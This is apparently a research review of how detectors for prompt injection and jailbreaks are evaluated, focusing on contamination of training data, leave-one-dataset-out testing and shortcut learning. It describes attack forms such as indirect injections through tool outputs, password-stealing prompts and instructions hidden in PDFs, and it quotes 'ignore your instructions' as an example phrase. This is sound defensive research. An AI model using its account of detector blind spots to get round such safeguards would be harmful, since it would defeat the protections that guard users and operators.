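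AUROC is a fairer measure here because it doesn't depend on a threshold. With 100 requests of each kind, the 95% interval is about ±0.07 for GuardNet and ±0.08 for ProtectAI v2. GuardNet's lead of 0.147 is therefore probably real, while its lead of 0.097 over deepset's detector is borderline. GuardNet seems somewhat better than these detectors at telling harmful requests from benign ones. It had also seen labelled examples of harmful requests, because it was trained on BeaverTails.

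### Memorisation or a change of task

Neves and colleagues argue that ProtectAI v2 did well on the private set because that set overlaps with public data, and failed on JBB-Behaviors because it couldn't generalise to attacks published after its release. But the private prompts were never public, so ProtectAI v2 can't have trained on them, and they are closer to fresh items than JBB-Behaviors is. A detector that had memorised public test items should do worse on the private set, and this one did better. The language model that wrote the private prompts may have repeated well-known attack formulas, as the team acknowledges, and ProtectAI v2 may have recognised those. Recognising a familiar type of attack would be a less serious problem than having memorised the test.

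The dates don't fit well either. The security company Protect AI switched its LLM Guard toolkit to the v2 model in a release after 14 March 2024, according to its changelog. JBB-Behaviors became public in April 2024, so the model and the benchmark are about the same age, and many of the harmful requests are older than both. The backbone, DeBERTaV3, was pretrained too early for its data to include either test.

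The developer's documents suggest that the task explains the result instead. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* states that the detector "does not detect jailbreak attacks". *NEW to LLM Guard*, Protect AI's announcement of the model, says the company deliberately removed most jailbreaks from the training data because it thought a separate model should handle them. JBB-Behaviors is even further from the detector's task, since its 200 requests contain neither injections nor jailbreaks. ProtectAI v2 flagged one of them, so it was right 199 times if judged by whether each request is an injection.

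Its training may even have taught it to let such requests through. The model card lists Salad-Data, a large collection of harmful questions, among the training sources. The card doesn't include their labels, but a developer building a detector only for injections could reasonably have labelled these questions benign.

Three other detectors had the same trouble. The jackhhao detector, which looks for jailbreaks, flagged only 8 of the 100 harmful requests. Corll tested paraphrased requests from JailbreakBench on a from-scratch detector and on Meta's pretrained Prompt Guard 2, and each caught about 21%. Corll first took this as a shared weakness, then read the prompts and found requests about bomb-making and identity theft that made no attempt to override any instructions. The from-scratch detector had caught 96% of the attacks in Corll's own test, so a detector with no pretraining can also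 have a similarly large drop in detection rate when the task changes.

The evidence on whether ProtectAI v2 generalises well to new injections is mixed. Protect AI reports a recall of 99.74% on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not used in training. Corll measured a recall of 48% on an early test set of 2,386 prompts, although the public sources for that set later turned out to include some harmful requests mislabelled as injections.

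Outsiders can't check for overlap, because the model card names only 7 of 22 public datasets. In *Details of training dataset(s)*, a discussion on the model's page, a user called timesler asked what the training data were. The company's representative replied that the company balances transparency with confidentiality, and pointed back to the card. To test for memorisation, a researcher would need newly written injections and a control model trained from scratch.

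### The language models that beat GuardNet

Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B beat GuardNet on both measures. Llama's lead may be larger than reported, because its recall and false-alarm rate give an F1 of 0.915, while the published F1 is 0.807. At least one of these published figures is wrong.

The comparison can't show why the two models won. Both could have seen harmful requests from JBB-Behaviors or its sources in training. They also handle language much better than a 47-million-parameter network, and developers commonly train such models to refuse harmful requests, which is close to the task in this test.

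The results also depend on the threshold and the wording of the question. Qwen2.5-7B flagged only 28 harmful requests, but its AUROC of 0.802 shows that it usually scored harmful requests higher than benign ones. Neves and colleagues asked each language model for the probability of a prompt injection and of a jailbreak, then used the higher of the two. A model that follows the literal wording should give a plain harmful request a low score on both.

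The dataset allows a simple first check for exposure, because Chao and colleagues recorded the source of every request. According to Meta, Llama 3.1's pretraining data ends in December 2023. By then, the 18 requests from AdvBench were public, but the 55 that Chao and colleagues wrote were not. If Llama caught a much larger share of the AdvBench requests than of the original ones, and a from-scratch detector trained without AdvBench did not, exposure would be a likely reason. With so few requests, the difference in Llama's recall would have a 95% interval of about plus or minus 15 points, so only a large effect would show. The check also wouldn't cover the data used after pretraining, when a developer teaches the model to refuse. Newly written requests would provide a better test.

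### Corll's linear detector

Corll's detector is simpler than GuardNet and much better documented. It breaks a prompt into overlapping runs of three to five characters, called character n-grams. For example, "ignore" contains "ign", "gnor" and "ignor". A linear support vector machine (SVM) gives each of up to 15,000 n-grams a weight, adds up the weights of those present and flags the prompt if the total is above zero. It learns the weights entirely from 5,000 labelled examples, with no pretrained component.

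Corll arranged the examples in a grid of eight attack types and four languages (English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic). Each cell pairs attacks with benign prompts of similar topic, length and format, so the detector can't succeed just by recognising a language or a writing style. Public data could fill 31 of the 32 cells. After finding the early leaks, Corll set the test prompts aside before training and used content hashes to confirm that the training set contained no exact copies of them, though this check can't detect paraphrases.

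On 524 test prompts, the SVM scored an F1 of 0.921 and the 22-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.591. Both had a precision of about 0.885, so the gap came from recall. The SVM missed 10 of the 248 attacks, and Prompt Guard 2 missed 138.

The SVM and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 differ in both training data and task. The SVM trained on examples from the same eight attack types and four languages as the test, while Corll used Prompt Guard 2 without further training. Prompt Guard 2 also targets a narrower range of attacks than the test covers. According to Mozilla.ai's page *Prompt Guard 2*, Meta dropped the first version's "injection" class and concentrated on explicit attacks. Corll's test includes less explicit ones, such as prompts that probe for hidden system instructions.

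Language is a less likely explanation. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the 86-million-parameter version uses a different, multilingual backbone, mDeBERTa, yet Corll found nearly the same recall with it.

The threshold affects this result too. Prompt Guard 2's F1 is lower than the 0.642 that flagging every prompt in this test would give. At its default threshold of 0.5, it raises few false alarms but misses many attacks, which greatly lowers F1 when nearly half the prompts are attacks.

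Training data can also change a score by several points even when the model stays the same. Corll trained the same kind of SVM on matched and unmatched examples and tested both versions on the same prompts. The average F1 was 0.837 with the matched examples and 0.788 with the unmatched ones. A comparison between detectors trained on different data therefore combines this effect with any effect of pretraining.

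When tested on data unlike its training data, the SVM raised more false alarms than Prompt Guard 2, the pretrained detector. It wrongly flagged 51.9% of 2,386 benign documents about security, many of which quote or discuss attacks, while Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged 21.3%. Pretraining may help a detector tell a quoted attack from a real one, which is hard to do from character fragments alone.

Corll's result is good evidence that a detector can score above 0.9 on this task without pretraining, and therefore without exposure to test data through a pretrained backbone. It reveals little about whether contamination inflates Prompt Guard 2's scores on public benchmarks, because that pretrained detector lost on Corll's test, and its low score there doesn't need contamination to explain it.

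### Eight small networks with the same training data

In *Comparative Benchmarking of Deep Learning Architectures for Detecting Adversarial Attacks*, Kushnerov, Shevchuk and colleagues (2026) trained eight networks for the same task on the same 27,462 prompts from the Malicious Prompt Detection Dataset, half of them malicious, and tested them on another 5,886. A BiLSTM that reads whole words was the most accurate at 96.8%. A network that reads single characters reached 96.3% with only 23,873 parameters. The Transformer, the type of network behind DeBERTa and modern language models, came last at 91.9%.

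Neves and colleagues cite this result as evidence that small networks can beat Transformers. But this Transformer was also trained from scratch, so the result doesn't show whether small networks can beat pretrained detectors. It was also tiny. The word-level networks use a vocabulary of 20,000 words with 64 numbers for each, so embeddings account for 1.28 million of the Transformer's 1.30 million parameters. The rest of the network has only about 21,000 parameters, compared with 184 million in the DeBERTa detectors that GuardNet was tested against.

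The results on outside datasets are more useful for judging the claim about ProtectAI v2. On 1,500 heavily disguised attacks, the best word-level BiLSTM from the main test caught 21%, and a character-level one caught 55%. Kushnerov and colleagues attribute the difference to the disguises, which turn familiar words into strings outside the word-level networks' vocabulary. The word-level BiLSTM saw no text outside its listed training set, so a detector's score can fall from 97% to 21% without any exposure in pretraining.

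All eight networks also flagged all 2,100 "forbidden questions" and passed at least 96% of ordinary questions from Quora. This is the reverse of ProtectAI v2's result on JBB-Behaviors. It suggests that a detector with no pretraining can learn to flag harmful questions if its training labels treat them as malicious. However, eight perfect scores from such different networks are suspicious. Kushnerov and colleagues state that none of the outside samples overlapped with the training set, but the questions could still share a template with the training prompts.

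Their design lacks only a pretrained model for comparison. A researcher could add one by training the same DeBERTa network twice on these prompts, once from Microsoft's pretrained weights and once from random ones. The architecture, labels and task would be the same, so any difference in scores would come from pretraining. DeBERTaV3 is older than the public attack datasets, so any lead the pretrained version has should reflect language ability alone. A newer backbone could then be compared with it.

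## A detector comparison sorted by contamination risk

Kushnerov and colleagues compared from-scratch networks only with one another. In *Prompt-Injection Classification*, Behring (2026) trained a from-scratch detector and several pretrained ones on the same labelled prompts, then tested them alongside two of Protect AI's published detectors. The project also applies the idea of contamination tiers by labelling each system according to how likely it is to be contaminated.

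It is one person's prototype. *Project specification (filled at end of Phase 0)* (2026) allows about two and a half working days, and *Project at a glance* calls its author "the candidate", which suggests a job application. But Behring published 81 decision records with the results, so anyone can check how each system got its label.

### Why the project has tiers

The original plan was to compare Behring's own detectors with two general language models and some off-the-shelf detectors. *Reference scorer slate and contamination stratification* (2026), the decision record that set up the tiers, explains the problem with this plan: none of the comparison systems was certain to be free of the test data. Protect AI discloses its training data only in part, and the language models learned from most of the public web. The same worry applied to ModernBERT, the pretrained backbone of Behring's own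 detectors. The record therefore sorts eight planned systems under four labels:

- "Verified disjoint" means that Behring knows all of the training data and has checked them for overlap. Only the from-scratch detector qualifies.
- "Backbone-partial-disjoint" means that the labelled training data are known but the backbone may have seen the test texts in pretraining. This covers three detectors built on ModernBERT.
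- "Suspected contamination" means that there is evidence of overlap with at least one of the project's datasets. Protect AI's two detectors have this label.
- "Vendor black box" means that the developer does not disclose the training data. This was the label for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The language models were meant to show how well a system could do if it had memorised everything. It is fair to argue that a clean detector that beat them would have done so despite their advantage. A second argument in the record is that if the clean detector lost, the gap would set an upper limit on the effect of contamination. That holds only if the language model would have done at least as well as the clean detector without exposure. Suppose a language model scores 95% but would have scored 80% unexposed, and a clean detector scores 90%. Contamination has then raised the language model's score by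 15 points, but the gap between the two systems is only 5.

Behring never ran this comparison. In *Rung slate narrowing* (2026), the estimated cost of using the language models rose from about $14 to $240, and Behring dropped both models, leaving the black-box tier empty. The estimate looks too high for the main test because it allows for about 13,000 prompts, roughly twelve times the test's 1,101 items. Behring trained each in-house detector twelve times, so the estimate probably counts every item once per training run, but a language model with fixed settings has to classify each item only once. At the record's figures of 2,000 tokens per item and $2.50 per million tokens, GPT-4o could have done the whole test for about $5.50.

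### The detectors and the evidence for their labels

Behring's training data contain 4,707 attacks and 17,246 benign texts. The attacks are direct injections, which a user types straight into the prompt. They come from four public collections: deepset's dataset, HackAPrompt, and Gandalf and Mosscap from the security company Lakera. The benign texts come from two chat datasets, LMSYS-Chat-1M and UltraChat. Behring left out one of the four attack collections in each training run, and repeated this with three random seeds.

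Five detectors have results on the main test:

- TF-IDF with logistic regression is the from-scratch detector. It counts words and short character sequences, gives less weight to those that occur in many texts, and fits one coefficient to each.
- The frozen ModernBERT probe passes each text through an unchanged ModernBERT and fits a linear classifier to the output.
- ModernBERT with low-rank adapters (LoRA) also keeps the original weights fixed, but trains small additions to them. For a weight matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, a rank-8 adapter has 12,288 trainable numbers, compared with 589,824 in the matrix itself.
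- ProtectAI v1 and v2 are fine-tuned DeBERTaV3 networks that Protect AI publishes. A company called Laiyer.ai fine-tuned v1 in 2023, and Protect AI fine-tuned v2 in 2024. Behring ran them as published.

Behring also trained a version of ModernBERT with all its weights adjustable, but a storage failure kept it out of the main test. The from-scratch detector matters most for a contamination check, but Behring added it late. According to *Trained-rung-slate expansion* (2026), the first plan had skipped it.

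Its "verified disjoint" label is well supported, though "verified" is slightly too strong. *Evidence*, the project's audit page, reports no exact copies between the training and test splits, and no pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more. (Cosine similarity here compares the lists of numbers that a small language model produces for two texts.) However, when Behring tried the method on 50 pairs of prompts at a looser threshold of 0.80, it missed 6 of 18 duplicates. It would miss at least as many at 0.85, so some paraphrases may have got through. A separate scan flagged one of XSTest's 450 prompts. Leaks this small could hardly change a word-counting model's score on 1,101 items.

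The evidence on Protect AI's detectors is partly wrong. The audit page puts both under "suspected contamination" on the grounds that their model cards list deepset's dataset and Gandalf, two of the four attack collections. *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection*, the card for v1, does list two of the four, but they are Gandalf and HackAPrompt, not deepset's dataset. The v2 card lists none of them. Behring assumed that v2 kept v1's training data, but Protect AI describes v2 as using a new dataset.

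An overlap with these collections would matter little on the main test, which doesn't include any of them. It would only mean that Protect AI's detectors had learned from some of the same attacks as Behring's. Overlap with XSTest matters more, because XSTest supplies 450 of the 1,101 test items. The audit page doesn't rule this out, but Protect AI's card for v2 lists a copy of XSTest as training data. The entry ends in "1_full_compliance", which probably means the company used only the prompts that a language model had answered in full.

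### Scores on familiar attacks

Behring's main measure is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. It can be estimated by ranking the items from highest score to lowest and averaging the precision at each attack. In the earlier example with four attacks and four benign inputs, the precisions are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6, so the AUPRC is about 0.85. The chance level is the share of attacks in the test.

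On validation prompts from the same collections as the training data, Behring reports an AUPRC of 0.971 for the from-scratch detector, 0.974 for ModernBERT with adapters and 0.653 for the frozen probe. Like Corll's SVM, the from-scratch detector scores very high without any exposure in pretraining. ModernBERT may have seen the attack prompts in pretraining, since all four attack collections were public before its release, but its language ability and any exposure together gave it a lead of only 0.003.

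The task may also be easier than it looks, because all the attacks come from one group of collections and all the benign texts from another. A detector can therefore do well by recognising where a text came from. Corll's matched prompts make that shortcut much harder, but Behring's random split of the data does not prevent it, so an AUPRC of 0.97 here is weak evidence that a detector can recognise injections in general.

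### Scores on other kinds of attack

The main test replaces the familiar attacks with five other public datasets. It uses 50 attacks from BIPIA, 62 from InjecAgent (which hides instructions in what an AI agent's tools return), all 200 requests from JBB-Behaviors, all 450 prompts from XSTest and all 339 harmless sentences from NotInject. Of these items, 412 count as attacks and 689 as benign, so the chance level for AUPRC is 412/1,101, or 0.374.

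The AUPRC figures below, and the AUROC figures for Behring's detectors, come from *prompt-injection-detection-prototype*, the project's main page. The AUROC figures for Protect AI's detectors come from *Reference-scorer audit*.

| Detector | Label | AUPRC (95% interval) | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen ModernBERT probe | Backbone-partial-disjoint | 0.364 (0.354–0.375) | 0.515 (0.505–0.525) |
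| ProtectAI v1 | Suspected contamination | 0.361 (0.330–0.391) | 0.440 (0.409–0.469) |
| ProtectAI v2 | Suspected contamination | 0.314 (0.283–0.345) | 0.402 (0.369–0.437) |
| ModernBERT with adapters | Backbone-partial-disjoint | 0.293 (0.286–0.301) | 0.383 (0.374–0.392) |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | Verified disjoint | 0.291 (0.283–0.298) | 0.371 (0.362–0.381) |
| Chance | | 0.374 | 0.500 |

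No detector beats chance on AUPRC, and only the frozen probe does so on AUROC, by 0.015. But with 412 attacks and 689 benign items, an AUROC near 0.5 should have an interval of about ±0.035, which makes the probe indistinguishable from chance. The from-scratch detector and ModernBERT with adapters are still clearly below chance. The intervals for Protect AI's detectors are close to ±0.035, but those for Behring's own detectors are roughly a third as wide, probably because the calculation treats twelve scores for the same item as twelve separate items.

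The choice of labels explains part of this result. Of the 412 "attacks", 300 are harmful requests from JBB-Behaviors and XSTest that contain no injection. A perfect injection detector would rank the other 112 above everything else but would not separate the 300 from the benign items. Its AUROC would be (112 + 0.5 × 300)/412, or about 0.64. The test therefore penalises detectors for doing the job they were trained for, as JBB-Behaviors did to ProtectAI v2 in the GuardNet comparison. That detector's AUROC on JBB-Behaviors was similar in both studies, at 0.594 here and 0.600 there.

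Behring suggests that the detectors scored below chance because they learned the typical wording of direct injections. NotInject uses such wording in harmless sentences, while the attacks from BIPIA and InjecAgent mostly avoid it, so the detectors would rank many harmless sentences above attacks. This could easily produce scores this low, since a detector that ranked every NotInject sentence above every attack and ordered the rest at random would have an AUROC of about 0.25. Behring did not compare the scores of individual items and describes the explanation as consistent with the results but not demonstrated.

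### Whether exposure raised ModernBERT's scores

ModernBERT came out in December 2024, when all five test sets were already public, so its pretraining data could have included any of them, though NotInject was only two months old at the time. The detectors built on ModernBERT still don't do well on these sets. With adapters, ModernBERT scores 0.293, almost the same as the from-scratch detector's 0.291. This is evidence against assuming that a detector will score well on a public benchmark just because its backbone may have seen it.

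The result doesn't rule out an effect of exposure, because exposure can only help if the detector uses what its backbone memorised. Suppose ModernBERT had memorised every request in JBB-Behaviors together with its label. Behring trained the detectors to separate direct injections from ordinary chat, which doesn't teach them to treat a memorised "harmful" label as a sign of an attack. Exposure might help much more on a test whose labels match the detector's training.

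The frozen probe reached an AUROC of 0.515, against 0.371 for the from-scratch detector. Exposure probably doesn't explain this lead, because ModernBERT with adapters has the same backbone and almost none of the lead. A simpler explanation is that the probe learned less about the wording of direct injections, so that wording misled it less often. The probe's much lower validation score is consistent with this.

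The most informative comparison comes from a side experiment in which Behring also trained DeBERTaV3 on the same data to find out whether ModernBERT's longer input window mattered. DeBERTaV3 is older than all five test sets, so it can't have been exposed to them, while ModernBERT may have been. DeBERTaV3 scored 0.291 and 0.290 with two ways of handling long texts, and ModernBERT with adapters scored 0.293. Neither model scored above chance, which weakens the similarity of their scores as evidence against inflation.

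Like the networks of Kushnerov and colleagues, the from-scratch detector had no exposure in pretraining, yet it performs much worse on unfamiliar data. Its AUROC falls by 0.621 between the validation prompts and the main test, compared with 0.610 for ModernBERT with adapters. Behring set each detector's threshold to give at most 1% false alarms on validation data, but on held-out data the false alarm rate averaged 6.7% for the from-scratch detector and 11.5% for ModernBERT with adapters.

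### What a single label hides

The labels are useful even in this small project. Without them, a reader might treat all five scores alike, although only one comes from a system with fully known training data. Assigning the labels also requires the researcher to give a reason for each classification, which is how the errors about Protect AI's training data were found. But differences between tiers are very weak evidence about the effect of exposure.

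Each tier in the main test has only one or two detectors, so the tier averages are weak evidence that exposure raises scores. Average AUPRC rises from 0.291 for "verified disjoint" to 0.329 for "backbone-partial-disjoint" and 0.338 for "suspected contamination", but average AUROC is higher for "backbone-partial-disjoint" (0.449) than for "suspected contamination" (0.421). The two ModernBERT detectors differ by 0.071 in AUPRC, which is more than the difference between the highest and lowest tier averages.

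A larger test would not solve this, because each tier also has its own type of model. The only clean detector counts words, the middle tier uses ModernBERT, and the suspected tier uses DeBERTaV3 trained on different data. Any difference between tiers could come from the architecture, model size or labelled examples. *Evidence* describes a partial remedy of comparing attack styles that Protect AI's training data covered with styles it did not. Behring postponed this comparison because it would take at least 1,000 items per group, and the largest of the five test sets has 450.

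"Suspected contamination" is also too broad. *Reference-scorer audit* defines it as a known overlap with one or more of the project's sources. A detector would get this label whether it had trained on a few prompts from one training collection or on the whole test with the correct answers. The label also doesn't show whether the exposure raised the detector's score. The card for Protect AI's v2 detector lists XSTest and the card for v1 does not, but v2 does worse on XSTest, with an AUROC of 0.391 against 0.544. Fine-tuning on XSTest may even have lowered v2's score, if Protect AI labelled harmful questions as benign because they contain no injection, but the two versions also differ in other training data.

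A separate label for each combination of detector and test set would be more precise, and release dates already settle some of the cases that the audit page leaves open:

| Test set | TF-IDF detector | ModernBERT detectors | ProtectAI v1 (2023) | ProtectAI v2 (spring 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (August 2023) | Checked | Possible in pretraining | Not on its card | On its card, at least in part |
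| BIPIA (December 2023) | Checked | Possible in pretraining | Not on its card | Unknown |
| JBB-Behaviors (April 2024) | Checked | Possible in pretraining | Too old, except for reused requests | Unlikely, except for reused requests |
| NotInject (October 2024) | Checked | Possible in pretraining | Too old | Too old |

Protect AI's detectors can't have seen NotInject, which makes up nearly a third of the main test on which Behring suspects them of contamination.

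### Mozilla's contamination column

Mozilla.ai, which the Mozilla Foundation set up, labels combinations of this kind in the catalogue for any-guardrail, its library for running different detectors through one interface. Each detector's page lists benchmark scores, and a warning sign in the "Contam." column marks some of them.

Contributors appear to set this value by hand. According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, they enter each score in a data file with a true-or-false field for contamination. In the example, the field is true for deepset's detector on deepset's own dataset, with the comment "deepset trained on this dataset". The page doesn't describe an automatic search for overlap or a rule for how much evidence a warning needs.

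The example entry is for the test part of the dataset, so a warning may mean only that the developer trained on another part of the same collection. That is weaker contamination than training on the test items, but it can still make the test easier.

*Jasper*, the page for a pair of injection detectors, marks only the deepset result, an F1 of 0.983. The unmarked results include a recall of 0.920 on Gandalf, F1 scores of 0.776 and 0.874 on two parts of BIPIA, and false alarms on 84% of NotInject sentences. *WildGuard* covers a detector from the Allen Institute for AI that also grades answers. The page marks an F1 of 0.956 on WildGuardMix, which the detector was trained on, and leaves five other results unmarked, including F1 scores of 0.811 on JBB-Behaviors and 0.861 on Aegis.

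The datasets differ in difficulty and in what they count as harmful, so the gap between marked and unmarked scores can't be read simply as inflation. WildGuard, for example, may do best on WildGuardMix simply because it was trained on the same definition of harm. In Mozilla's catalogue the contamination label changes along with the dataset, whereas Behring's tiers compare different detectors on the same items, so the label changes along with the detector. Estimating inflation requires comparing across both datasets and detectors, for example by running a from-scratch detector on WildGuardMix and Aegis to see whether it shows a similar gap.

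An unmarked result is also ambiguous, because it could mean either that someone checked for contamination and found none or that nobody knows. WildGuard, for example, is a fine-tuned language model, and the missing mark next to its XSTest result doesn't show whether its backbone's pretraining data included XSTest. Behring's scheme is better here because it has a label for undisclosed training data.

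Mozilla's catalogue treats two results as comparable only if they share the same dataset version, label definitions, metric, threshold rule and test software. Contamination is not one of these conditions, so a marked score and an unmarked one can still appear in the same ranking.

### A better layout

A stronger study would combine Mozilla's separate entry for each dataset with Behring's "unknown" category. It would also record how each exposure happened, because pretraining on unlabelled text and fine-tuning on labelled test items are too different to group together.

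Each tier also needs several detectors, all trained on the same labelled prompts. The clean tier could contain a word-counting model, a BiLSTM and a randomly initialised copy of ModernBERT to compare with the pretrained version. A second tier could hold backbones older than the test sets, such as DeBERTaV3, and a third newer ones of similar size. If the newer backbones did better than the older ones only on public items, exposure to those items would be a more likely reason than language ability.

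The researcher could also deliberately expose some of the older backbones to the test items, with and without labels. If even these showed no inflated scores, the study probably couldn't detect inflation in the others. General language models that receive only a prompt should be in a separate group, because nobody can match their training data.

Every detector, whatever its tier, should classify both the public items and fresh ones with the same label definitions. Behring's main test can't replace the fresh items, because all five of its datasets are public and most of its "attacks" belong to a different task.

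The extra training would be affordable, since *prompt-injection-detection-prototype* puts the cost of retraining all of Behring's detectors on rented hardware at about $125. The fresh items would cost more, because detecting 5 points of inflation takes about 1,600 of them, plus as many public items, under the earlier assumptions.

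## Holding out whole datasets: inflated scores without pretraining exposure

Behring's from-scratch detector showed that a high score on familiar data can mislead even when no backbone has seen the test items. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this inflation by testing the same detectors with the usual random splits, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, and with leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO). AUROC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with LODO, a gap of 8.4 points.

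### How a detector learns a dataset's style

Suppose all the attacks in a training set come from one collection and all the benign texts are emails from another. Every attack happens to begin with "Prompt:", and 70% contain a phrase such as "ignore your instructions". None of the emails begins with "Prompt:", but 5% contain such a phrase because they discuss attacks.

Training rewards whatever separates the two labels. The phrase alone classifies 82.5% of the texts correctly and the prefix alone classifies all of them, so the detector relies mostly on the prefix. A logistic regression might end up with this formula:

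log-odds of an attack = −3 + 6 × (has the prefix) + 1 × (has the phrase)

On a random split, the test texts come from the same two collections as the training texts, so the detector classifies them all correctly. But it misses an attack from elsewhere that has the phrase and lacks the prefix, because that text scores −2, a 12% probability of being an attack. It also flags a harmless question that begins with "Prompt:", which scores 3, or 95%.

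LODO can expose this fault only if there are more than two sources, because holding out the only attack collection leaves the detector no attacks to learn from. With several sources, the detector has to classify a collection whose style it has never seen, though it will still pass if that collection shares the prefix with one in the training data.

### Fomin's comparison

Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The detectors are linear probes. A general language model computes a hidden state for each prompt, which is a long list of numbers, and a logistic regression uses it to classify the prompt. The main results use Llama-3.1-8B. With three other models, the gap was 8.0, 15.4 and 16.5 points.

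Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only benign text, as in the example above. Mosscap is an especially easy one to recognise, because Fomin placed all its password-stealing attempts under the same system prompt about a secret password. Six datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy:

| Dataset | Share of attacks | Other prompts from it in training | Whole dataset held out | Gap |
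|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 points |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 points |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 points |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 points |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 points |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 points |

The deepset gap could easily be due to chance, since its test set has only 116 prompts. The two accuracy columns also use different samples of each dataset. But the large gaps are far beyond sampling error, and two of them are in datasets that mix attacks with benign prompts.

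Pretraining exposure can't explain these gaps, because the language model behind the probe is the same in both tests. Shortcuts may not explain all of them either, since a held-out dataset may contain a kind of attack that the other datasets barely cover. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, presumably because the probe had lost most of its examples of plain harmful requests. The best classification threshold also ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets, so a probe may rank the prompts in a new dataset fairly well and still misclassify many at a threshold of 0.5.

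LODO also leaves copies of held-out prompts in the training data when the same prompt appears in more than one dataset. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them benign, had an exact duplicate in another dataset, but mistakenly writes that LODO eliminates this leak. Similarly, a researcher who held out JBB-Behaviors but trained on AdvBench would leave 18 of JBB-Behaviors' harmful requests in the training data.

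### Features that identify the dataset

Fomin looked for shortcuts using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A classifier trained on these features identified each prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, against a baseline of 5.6%. The information a detector needs to take the shortcut is therefore easy to extract.

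Fomin then trained an attack detector on the features and retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. A feature's retention is the smallest fraction of its original weight that it kept in any of these retraining runs. One feature kept only 3% of its weight without the jayavibhav data, so almost all its usefulness for detecting attacks depended on that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had a retention below one half, compared with 44% for Gemma-3-27B. The cutoff of one half is arbitrary, and the 28% would become 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

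These features may not cause the gap. Deleting all 14 changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin explicitly does not claim they are the cause. Other features seem to carry the same information. Removing the 16 directions in the hidden state that best identified the dataset lowered LODO accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. This suggests some of what identifies a dataset also helps identify attacks, which would make the shortcut hard to remove. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

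### Results for existing guard models

Fomin also ran published detectors on the same data. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections, Llama Guard caught 27.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B, when asked whether a prompt was safe, caught 7.1%. The probe caught 66.7% under LODO, but it also flagged 6.8% of benign prompts, compared with 0.4% for Prompt Guard 2. Raising the probe's threshold to match that 0.4% reduced its detection rate to 20.5%. The paper's summary that probes catch more indirect attacks at equal false alarm rates is therefore wrong for Prompt Guard 2, though it holds for Llama Guard.

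ProtectAI v2 caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and none of the harmful requests, which fits the earlier explanation that it failed on JBB-Behaviors because the task changed. The prompted model's result depends heavily on how the question is worded. In a separate test with four versions of the question, it detected between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, and with the version that reached 93%, it also flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails.

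LODO cannot test these published detectors for contamination, because Fomin could not retrain them without the dataset being tested. For example, Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI v2 both caught 100% of the password-stealing attempts. They may have been trained on similar prompts, or they may react to the system prompt that all the attempts share. Testing them on harmless questions under the same system prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

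### Why a clean baseline has the same fault

A detector trained from scratch learns from the same labelled examples as a pretrained one, so it can learn the same shortcuts. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences. On familiar data, the probes scored above 98% and the naive Bayes classifiers scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of the new requests, so their accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%.

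Two other studies tested pretrained and from-scratch detectors on unfamiliar data. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) built a classifier for five kinds of harmful Polish text on HerBERT, a pretrained Polish model. Its average F1 over the five categories fell from 0.911 on familiar data to 0.496 on 520 prompts in a different style. The average F1 of a model trained from scratch on word and character counts fell by almost the same amount, from 0.868 to 0.462.

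In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a word-counting model, DistilBERT and DeBERTaV3 on the same 27,093 prompts. They report that a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on familiar data still flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts from other public collections. With F1 kept at 0.95 or above, the lowest false alarm rate on those prompts was 24.1% for the word-counting model, 22.6% for DeBERTaV3 and 27.7% for DistilBERT. DistilBERT and DeBERTaV3 are both older than the public injection datasets, so exposure to those attacks in pretraining can't have produced the high F1 scores.

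Shire and Kim tried to reduce false alarms by adding harmless but suspicious-looking prompts to the training data. This removed nearly all false alarms on test prompts written in the same way, but most of those on prompts from outside collections remained. The result is also relevant to InjecGuard's improvement on NotInject, where one model had written both the training and the test sentences.

A model trained from scratch can get a perfect score by learning a shortcut. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) hid instructions in PDF files and wrapped each instruction in a fixed marker. A word-counting model scored perfectly on held-out files but failed their checks for shortcuts, probably because it had learned the markers.

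Comparison with a clean baseline therefore misses inflation that affects both models equally. Suppose a shortcut adds 20 points to both detectors' public scores. On fresh items without it, the pretrained detector falls from 95% to 75% and the from-scratch one from 90% to 70%. The equal drops correctly indicate no inflation from exposure, but both public scores still overstate performance on new attacks by 20 points.

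LODO has the opposite limitation, because it removes a dataset from the labelled examples but leaves the backbone's pretraining unchanged. Fomin's Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench's requests when AdvBench was held out, but only 42.8% of HarmBench's when HarmBench was held out. Llama 3.1's pretraining data could have included AdvBench but not HarmBench, which came out in 2024, so exposure might have helped on AdvBench. But the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which also came out in 2024, and HarmBench may differ more from the other training data.

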